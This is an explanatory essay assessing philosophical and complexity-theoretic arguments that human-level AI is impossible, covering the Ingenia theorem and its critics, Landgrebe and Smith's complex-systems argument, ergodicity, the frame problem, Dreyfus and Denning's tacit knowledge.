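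Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to proving NP-hardness without the size limit. But cryptography provides other evidence that learning can be hard. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) recalls a proof by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that a fast method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography. So if secure cryptography is possible, some rules are easy to apply but too hard to learn from examples, even for a learner without a tight size limit.

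### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that the time and data needed to learn human behaviour become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They infer that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They apply the argument to single abilities too, such as language, reasoning and perception, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind in pieces, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

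In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) restate the argument for an audience of psychologists. They predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and warn researchers against using AI systems in place of human participants in experiments.

Some of these conclusions would not follow even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". But if there are 2<sup>100</sup> situations, an AI that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in about 2<sup>93</sup>.

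Current systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard, at least in everyday situations. A chatbot usually gives a sensible reply to a message, whereas a hundred random letters almost never make one. The team maintains that today's AIs fail the standard, citing careful tests in which the systems behave unlike people. Such tests may well show that AI systems make strange mistakes, but a system that makes them can still do far better than chance.

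### One distribution or all of them

The most serious objection is that D has two meanings, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, because M has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

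Human behaviour is just one distribution, and a highly structured one. People's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects rather than random dots. A method might exploit this structure to learn human behaviour, yet be useless on Hirahara's examples. So the argument does not show that real engineers' task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Ingenia's task is easier in several ways but harder in another, because it requires a method that works on every distribution.

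Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the examples being about people, so "situation" could be replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The same steps would then show that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this in 2012.

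A defender might reply that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas intractability is about how the computation needed grows with the size of the input. Guerzhoy avoids this problem with a simpler example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the proof would also apply to it.

### Hard problems with easy cases

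Like most intractability results, the Ingenia theorem concerns the worst cases. Guerzhoy compares the situation to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for the special case called 2-SAT, where the formula is a list of conditions that each have the form "this or that".

Suppose you are planning a dinner under three conditions: Ann or Bob comes; Ann stays away or Cat comes; and Ann stays away or Cat stays away. If Ann comes, the second condition requires Cat to come, but the third then requires Ann to stay away, a contradiction. So Ann stays away, Bob comes, and all three conditions hold. Each condition has two options, so ruling out one forces the other, and a computer only has to follow the chains of consequences. It can do this quickly even for thousands of guests, when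 there are far too many possible guest lists to check one by one. If each condition had three options, ruling out one would still leave two, so the chains would branch.

You can therefore conclude little about a particular formula from the fact that SAT is NP-hard without looking at the formula's structure, and the same is true of a particular learning problem and the fact that learning in general is NP-hard. Researchers do not even know whether NP problems that are hard in the worst case must be hard on average. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but the basic ingredient of cryptography does not exist. They have also called this world "Learnabilica", because many kinds of learning would be feasible on average there. Their results suggest that we probably do not live in such a world,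 but nobody has ruled it out.

Another objection, raised in *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013), is that complexity theory describes how computing requirements grow as inputs get ever larger, while real minds and machines are finite. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability, since a search that takes 40,000 years is a practical problem. But NP-hardness alone does not establish the input size at which a problem becomes infeasible. An algorithm that takes 1.01<sup>n</sup> steps is exponential, yet it needs only about 21,000 steps when n is 1,000, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n<sup>10</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup>. A forecast about the next few decades would need an estimate of how the computation required to learn human behaviour grows with input size, and of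 how complex everyday situations are.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy describes three barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour, and nobody has one. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This condition excludes very little, although according to Guerzhoy they imply that it is significant. It allows distributions full of meaningless strings that no person would ever produce.

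Whether an AI can learn human-like behaviour depends heavily on how "human-like" is defined, as an example from cryptography shows. Suppose people encrypt some of their messages and the AI lacks the keys. No efficient learner could predict the encrypted text, so the AI would fail on these messages if being human-like meant producing exactly the same text. But Fortnow proves that a model which fits the output of a cryptographic random-number generator as well as possible will treat that output as almost purely random, and no efficient test can distinguish the output from true randomness. An AI that sent random strings where people send encrypted ones could therefore seem perfectly human-like. Fortnow argues that machine learning handles complexity in general this way, by assigning probabilities to what it cannot work out.

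A defender could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. A person with pen and paper can compute a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. If examples of human behaviour include the results, some of that behaviour may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people have to write down the intermediate steps, and that examples with those steps may be much easier to learn from. Without the steps, the task becomes artificial, like predicting a message enciphered with a secret random key. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures or only known ones for which computer code already exists, in which case an AI that has read the code does not need to infer the procedure from its results.

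The remaining barrier is that learning methods come with built-in assumptions. To see why they need these assumptions, suppose that each situation is a string of 10 bits and the right response is either yes or no. A learner that has seen the right responses to 1,000 of the 1,024 possible situations must still guess the other 24, and nearly 17 million combinations of answers to those 24 are consistent with what it has seen. If all of them are equally likely, no method does better on average than tossing a coin.

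The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one such theorem for learning from labelled examples and another for optimization, or searching for the best option. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. Any successful learner must prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others, and that preference must happen to suit the world.

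Computer scientists call such a preference an inductive bias. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so what they learn about a cat's ear in one corner carries over to the others. This works well for photographs because objects look much the same wherever they are, but it would not help if the pixels were shuffled.

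The Ingenia theorem concerns a shortage of time, rather than the shortage of information that the no-free-lunch theorems concern. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short rule fits all the data but is hard to find. A good inductive bias can help with both shortages, because it leaves fewer rules to consider. A repaired proof would therefore have to show that no bias available to engineers makes human behaviour learnable in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a suitable bias, but he knows of no proof that they cannot.

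He also concedes that he has not proved the opposite of the team's claim. Nobody has shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits the team with making their argument precise enough for others to find the flaw. He thinks many informal arguments against language models also amount to the claim that some ability is too hard to learn from a feasible amount of data.

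*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest rely on the theorem in the main text of their 2026 article but do not discuss his objection there. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repaired proof.

### Evolution and children

Nature has already produced human minds, which counts against the claim that producing them is intractable by any means. Guerzhoy argues that if evolution is a physical process and the task is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. The long history of life on Earth does little to remove the difficulty, because the number of steps required grows exponentially, and the supercomputer described above would complete only about 2<sup>115</sup> steps in a billion years. A less drastic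 conclusion is that producing human minds was never intractable. It may be an easier case of a hard general problem, as 2-SAT is of SAT.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. It had no target, and any organism that survived and reproduced was good enough. This is a fair reply, and it means the theorem does not apply to evolution. But engineers do not have to imitate people either. Some chess programs learned by playing against themselves, and they play better than any human without playing like one. The team writes of "human-like or human-level" cognition as if one proof could cover both, but a proof about imitating people would not apply to a machine that reached human-level results by other means.

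A child's learning is much closer to Ingenia's task, because children learn largely from examples of what people say and do. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is a form of computation, so on their own view a child's brain runs some learning method. That method succeeds within a few years. A five-year-old has been alive for about 160 million seconds and has met only a tiny fraction of the situations she can handle. If no feasible method could learn human behaviour from examples, she could not have learned it either.

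Children probably learn human behaviour because they start with a brain that evolution has already fitted to the job. If so, human behaviour is learnable with the right inductive bias, and Ingenia, who may use any conceivable method, may use whatever a child's brain does. Real engineers do not know what method the brain uses. It is an open question whether they can find an equally good bias, or make up for a worse one with far more data and computing power than any child has.

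## The argument that minds and environments cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program could exist, and argue that nobody could find it in time. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, see the problem in the mathematics that such a program would need. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI, by which they mean an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book first came out in 2022, and they answered its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

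1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To reproduce a system's behaviour, a computer therefore needs an adequate model of that system.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, except of some parts of it or for limited purposes.
4. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
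5. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, claim that we cannot obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to model complex systems such as minds. They do not claim that such a system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we had the right equations. The limit they describe is therefore practical, though they state their conclusion as strongly as if it held in principle.

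*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists seven features of complex systems in their sense. The systems' parts and boundaries change over time. The parts are of many kinds, which interact in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. Energy from outside keeps the systems from settling down. Their behaviour depends on context, and it is chaotic, meaning that small initial differences can grow into large ones. The systems are also non-ergodic, and most of the formal argument depends on this feature.

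Chaos does not rule out useful predictions. Several bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, yet, as Simon points out, NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away, and changed the asteroid's path. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that living things have all seven features at once. But Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that their book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict. That definition makes it trivially true that we cannot model complex systems, and the hard part is showing that human intelligence depends on such a system.

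### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many separate runs at a single moment. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because the average is about 3.5 whether one person rolls it a million times or a million people roll one die each. Suppose instead that a factory makes faulty dice, half of which always land on 1 and half on 6. Rolling these dice is non-ergodic because the average across a large batch is still 3.5, but anyone who keeps rolling the same die will average either 1 or 6.

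Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the idea with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged across players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a player who plays long enough will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

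Suppose everyone starts with 100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have 225, half have 90 and a quarter have 36. The average is 110.25, though only one player in four is ahead. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,000, while the typical player has about 0.5. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with enormous fortunes pull up the average.

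This can mislead a learning machine. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually aiming to collect as much reward as possible on average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of the gamble in which players choose what fraction of their wealth to stake. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth but ruins almost every player. A standard learning method staked less but still lost money. Methods adapted to non-ergodic rewards did better, and at least two learned to win. One of these learns to rescale wealth so that the average gain reflects a single player's long-run growth. So far, researchers have tried the adapted methods only in fairly simple environments.

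The gamble is nonetheless easy to model. If a player stakes a fraction f of their wealth each round, the typical growth factor per round is √((1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)). This peaks at about 1.006 when f is a quarter, so a player who always stakes a quarter would typically turn 100 into about 186 after 100 rounds. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and have a complete one-line model. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

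### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

A machine-learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of training examples. Learning theory gives conditions under which its error on new cases will also be low, the standard one being that these cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the distribution in use will differ from the one in training. Good results in training and testing then provide "no guarantee as to future performance". They believe machines always face this problem when dealing with human behaviour and its surroundings.

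But non-ergodicity and distribution shift are different properties. If someone studies one of the faulty dice and keeps rolling it, the process is non-ergodic but there is no shift. Someone who learns the odds of a fair die and then gets a loaded one does face a shift, even though rolling either die is ergodic. The two properties can also occur together, as when someone studies a die that always lands on one and is then handed a die that always lands on six. Baumann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a delivery robot may end up in a small town or a big city. The rules of each place never change, but a robot trained to do well on average across both may do badly in either, so it needs to learn what works in the place where it is.

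Hanneke (2022), in *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, proves a theorem about learning from non-ergodic data. The learner repeatedly sees an input, predicts the response and then finds out the true one. It keeps a growing list of candidate rules and relies more on those that have recently predicted well. In the long run, its average error is no worse than that of any fixed rule, provided the inputs are stationary, meaning that their statistical pattern stays the same over time. The responses can be almost anything. Earlier theorems also required ergodicity, which Hanneke calls "superfluous". The result also covers some non-stationary inputs.

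The theorem shows that non-ergodicity by itself does not make learning impossible, but it does not show that machines can learn everything. Hanneke's learner is told the right answer after every prediction, which real-world systems often are not. Its performance is also only as good as that of the best fixed rule, and in a fast-changing environment every fixed rule may be poor.

When a shift does occur, the system loses a guarantee, but it may still work, and under some conditions a weaker guarantee survives. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives a limit on the extra error a system can make in new conditions. The limit depends on how much the old and new conditions differ, how complex the system is, how many examples it was trained on, and how well any single rule could do in both conditions. If no single rule does well in both, the limit is too high to be useful.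 So the size and kind of shift matter, and Landgrebe and Smith do not estimate either. Almost any new situation differs from past ones in some way, for people as well as machines.

### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Some defenders of AI appeal to the universal approximation theorems. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems that some network could produce it.

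Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data would find it. This reply succeeds, and the hardness results for learning in the previous section support it. They also object that a complex system may have no stable function to approximate. This is less convincing, because a network can take the history of a situation as part of its input. The best reply to "yes" changes during a conversation, but the rule that leads from the whole conversation so far to a good reply may change very little.

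Other defenders appeal to the physical thesis, which implies that a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith correctly call this thesis a conjecture. They add that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require knowing the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of everything in the environment that affects them. Nobody can measure all that, which is a good objection to the idea that the physical thesis shows engineers how to build AGI. But the objection applies only to copying a particular brain in complete detail, and most AI research has other aims.

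Their remaining reply is that even a perfect simulation of a brain could not predict an open environment. That is correct, but real brains cannot either. A simulated brain that responded to events as well as the original would match a person's performance, which is all AGI requires.

### Coping without a complete model

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, reconstructs two arguments from the first edition of the book. Both use the idea of an "adequate and synoptic" model, which roughly means a model that one could use to build or imitate a system, with any errors too small to matter for the purpose. The coping argument is:

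1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. People cope with a world full of such systems.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by having adequate and synoptic models of some of them.
4. So our brains are not computers.

The emulation argument is about the brain itself:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. Our brains are systems of this kind.
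3. Without such a model, nobody can emulate a brain faithfully enough.
4. If nobody can emulate a brain faithfully enough, brains are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

Simon uses "brains are computers" to mean that computation explains human-level intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that some systems have no adequate and synoptic model, but he rejects the book's short proof of this. According to the proof, a model running on a computer is a process in a simple, predictable machine, so it can only model something equally simple. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents.

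His main objection to the coping argument is that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, markets and other people, then we don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If "cope" means only getting by with rules of thumb that sometimes fail, a computer could do that too.

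Simon finds a similar ambiguity in the emulation argument. Forecasters cannot say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a computer model might fail to predict what Simon would choose in a difficult situation and still be as intelligent as a person. He compares such a model to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, though people still made music with it.

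Simon concludes only that computers might be able to do what human intelligence does. Landgrebe and Smith have denied that the coping argument is theirs, and they agree that it is flawed. Yet their 2026 paper says that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and it calls this ability intelligence. If so, a physical system can cope with such processes without a complete mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains cope in a way that no computer could, but they would need a separate argument for that. It is also doubtful that brains are unprepared, since they are shaped by a long evolution and usually by years of learning.

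### Perfect and partial models

Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, notes that saying we cannot model complex systems may mean either that no known method works (an "epistemic cannot") or that no method could ever work (a "logical cannot"). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical kind but offer evidence only for the epistemic kind. They compare their result to the proof that no program solves the halting problem, but give no such proof. When the book came out, Smith told the University at Buffalo (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as pessimistic.

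Rapaport also denies that AI needs to emulate the brain. For him, emulation means doing something in the same way as the original, while simulation only requires getting the same results, which is mostly what AI researchers want. A self-driving car, likewise, does not need a mathematical proof of safety to be useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, overlooking the possibility of using a rocket.

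Leaving things out of a model can even be an advantage. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. A balloonist, for example, does not need to know the position of every gas atom in the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never demanded perfection, and that nobody knows how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness. But they accept that partial models exist. They describe language models as computable partial models of mostly correct syntax, and in a footnote to their 2026 paper they call them "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when people review the output carefully. It then takes experiments to find out how much of human intelligence partial models can reproduce.

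### Performance under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a weakness of machine learning. Programs that detect AI-written text, for example, do much worse on kinds of text they did not train on. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that training a detector on several collections of text helped, but that it still did far worse on a new collection than on familiar ones.

Language models train on a very broad mixture of material. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this makes many new subjects less foreign to them, because their training data probably included something similar. They can still fail when the goal changes or a hidden assumption no longer holds, even if they did well on tests that resembled that data.

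In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five language models 80 programming problems to solve in five rare languages, which programmers had invented largely as curiosities. Programs in one of them, Whitespace, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like the script of a play. Python has more than 300 times as many public code repositories as the most common of the five. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the rare languages. The models had full documentation, and adding three worked examples raised their scores by less than one percentage point on average. The rare languages are also awkward by design, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain the whole drop.

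A follow-up study three months later got very different results. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six AI agents that could edit files, run programs and keep their work between attempts, using four of the five languages. The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then tested the results and made corrections. Vaughan (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages*, names Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the strongest agents. GPT-5.4 was among the models that had done so badly in the earlier study. Vaughan also reports a gap of 88.4 percentage points between the best and worst agents, so the best must have solved at least 88% of the problems.

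Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with unseen data will show that machines cannot handle sequences of symbols absent from their training. The follow-up study is evidence against this, at least for programming. Its best agents handled an unfamiliar task by turning it into a familiar one, much as a human programmer might. But a programming language has fixed rules, and running a program quickly shows whether it works. Negotiations and friendships offer neither advantage, so the study is weaker evidence about the open social settings that Landgrebe and Smith consider hardest for machines.

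## Relevance, common sense and skill that cannot be written down

A good negotiator notices when the other side goes quiet and ignores the wallpaper, but she probably could not explain how she does either. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than half a century about whether a machine could do the same. Much of that argument grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described and named in 1969.

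### The frame problem in logic

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to plan by proving in formal logic what its actions would lead to. Suppose such a program controls a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room. It has a rule that after the robot pulls a wagon out of a room, the wagon is outside. The program can deduce from this rule where the wagon will be, but not that the walls will still be white or that the robot will still have the key, because the rule doesn't exclude the possibility that pulling the wagon changes those things too.

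One remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change. For example, one axiom would state that pulling a wagon leaves the colour of the walls the same, and another that unlocking a door does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

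A single default rule would be better, that an action leaves everything as it was unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this because adding premises to a classical proof never removes a conclusion. A conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn when there is an exception, for instance if the robot drags the wagon through wet paint. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

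These logics had problems of their own. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. A simple rule that as little as possible should change permits an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Nothing explains the unloading, but the rule depends only on the number of changes, and this outcome replaces one change, the man's death, with another.

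Later logics handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved". McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, already thought so. He wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for this narrow version, but philosophers went on using it for something much wider.

### Finding what matters

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the American philosopher Dennett tells a story about robots that must get a battery out of a room containing a time bomb. The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon the battery is on will bring the battery out, and does so in time. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never concludes that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb out.

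R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about the wheels. The next model, R2D1, can label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

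A default rule would not have saved R1, because R1 in effect already used one. It assumed that nothing would move except what its plan mentioned. Working out the indirect effects of an action is called the ramification problem. R2D1 fails because checking whether each fact is relevant uses up the time it should have saved by ignoring the irrelevant ones. Dennett concludes that a robot has to ignore most of what it knows and find the relevant part without going through the rest.

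Better knowledge would not help R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last number matters, and R1D1 would still have to pick it out from all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which is about what to expect given past experience.

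Plans can also fail because of things nobody mentioned. Dennett quotes McCarthy on the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. An uncooperative solver suggests walking to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Nobody could exclude every such possibility in advance, and McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Most people assume the boat is usable, and drop the assumption if they learn that the oars are missing.

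The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went deeper still. In his view anything a thinker knows could turn out to bear on a given question, so there is no boundary, fixed in advance, within which to look. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and saw it as a fundamental barrier to explaining human belief as computation. (It is also behind his doubts about abduction.)

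The obstacle is working out what is relevant, not the amount of information stored. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves open how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins matter to its task. The AI researcher Drew McDermott noted that people also overlook consequences, so a machine does not have to be perfect. Fodor replied that human fallibility does not explain which consequences people treat as relevant.

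Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that Fodor makes the task look harder than it is by comparing individual thought to science. Scientists work together over months or centuries, with books and records, while a person usually has to decide within seconds and without such help. The objection is fair, because people do not review everything they know before each everyday action. It does not answer Fodor's question about the line, but it changes what an answer would have to explain. People find what matters often enough to get by, and Dennett accordingly calls the frame problem "everyone's problem" rather than a special defect of machines. A proof that no computer could do the same would need a further premise about how brains differ from computers.

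### Dreyfus on skilled coping

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected a few million stored facts to give a program common sense. Dreyfus believed the real difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant. Minsky suggested describing typical situations, such as a birthday party, together with the facts that normally matter in them. He called these descriptions "frames", which are not the same as frame axioms.

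Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed a frame for that, it would need another frame to select the first, and so on without end.

He argued that people avoid this regress because they do not start with neutral facts. Someone absorbed in leaving a room goes out without first identifying an object as a door, looking up what doors are for and inferring that it opens. Similarly, a person who gets to know a city mainly comes to see its streets differently, rather than learning a list of statements about it. A particular corner looks like the place to turn. When a response turns out badly, the learner begins to tell apart situations that used to seem the same. Dreyfus took these ideas from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) has separate chapters on the body, orderly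 behaviour without rules, and human needs, all of which help to make some things stand out and others fade.

In *Mind Over Machine*, Dreyfus (1986) did not consider AI impossible in principle. He thought that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing roughly like ours. By 2007 he saw promise in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described brain activity as settling into patterns shaped by past experience. So the regress argument supports an architecture limit that applies to programs working from stored facts and explicit rules, not to every possible machine.

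Dreyfus also did not think that a body was enough. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that continually consulted their sensors instead of keeping an internal model of their surroundings, so they had no model that could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but complained that the robots, like ants, responded only to a few fixed features, because their designers had settled in advance what could be relevant. He had the same complaint about Pengi, a program that played a video game by following rules and never learned anything. Brooks and Dennett later worked on a humanoid robot called Cog, which according to Dreyfus achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that it had been making progress on all of them, and blamed a shortage of graduate students.

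### Denning's five kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and the phrase is now popular with people who doubt that AI can do their jobs. *AI can't have tacit knowledge* (Akileish R, 2026) opens with it.

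The American computer scientist Peter Denning has built a much more ambitious argument on the idea. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, argues that human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge that machines can never have. The publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of it, and Denning's reasons for them do not all count against the same machines:

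- Common sense. Denning's example is Cyc, a database of everyday facts that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which were still not enough to turn expert systems into experts. This is good evidence against relying on hand-written facts and rules, but it has no bearing on systems that learn.
- Performance skills. A virtuoso violinist cannot describe to a beginner how to produce beautiful music. This also counts against written instructions. The violinist's pupils learn by listening, practising and being corrected, so a description is not the only way to pass on the skill.
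- Feelings and perceptions. A robot with no biological body, Denning writes, cannot grasp how the musician feels. If so, that excludes every computer, with or without a mechanical body. But like Searle's Chinese room argument, it concerns what the machine experiences rather than how well it plays.
- Daily interactions with other people and with our environment. Here the argument is strongest against systems that have no body and take no part in daily life. A robot that lived among people would at least be exposed to the same events.
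- Social and historical culture. Denning holds that larger language models will not acquire culture, because it is embodied. This is again aimed at systems without bodies, though people have put a great deal of their culture into writing.

Denning also makes a general argument, the "representation problem", which would apply to all computation. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in physical form. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, so no computer can have it.

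The word "encoding" is the problem, because people's inability to write down how they recognise a face does not show that no physical state of a machine could do the same work. The publisher's summary describes tacit knowledge as understanding that people cannot put into words and that cannot be captured in any symbolic form a machine can process. Polanyi's remark supports only the first part. Anyone who includes the second part in the definition makes it trivially true that machines lack tacit knowledge, but must then show that human skills depend on tacit knowledge in this stronger sense.

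Denning himself expects artificial neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to understand. If he is right, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody can articulate. His remaining claim is that computers cannot acquire human tacit knowledge, because nobody knows what to measure in the human body to reveal it. In Rapaport's terms, that is an epistemic "cannot" and not a logical one. The same reasoning would also imply that the violinist's pupils cannot learn from their teacher, since they do not measure anything in the teacher's body.

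Denning has also stressed the obstacle of context. He argued in a column, *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that machines cannot read the context in which people use them. In the book, he says that the assumptions behind a conversation rest on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones, without end. This resembles Dreyfus's regress and invites a similar response. People can tell whether a friend is joking without tracing all the conversations behind the joke, so understanding a context cannot require tracing the whole chain.

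### Know-how that nobody wrote

Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* contrasts two ways of getting a program to recognise strawberries. A programmer can write rules that check whether the object is red, dimpled and roughly conical, then try to cover every kind of light and every odd-shaped fruit. Or the programmer can show the program many strawberries until it recognises them. A neural network trained the second way ends up with a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a picture into an answer, but usually nobody could read a rule for strawberries from them.

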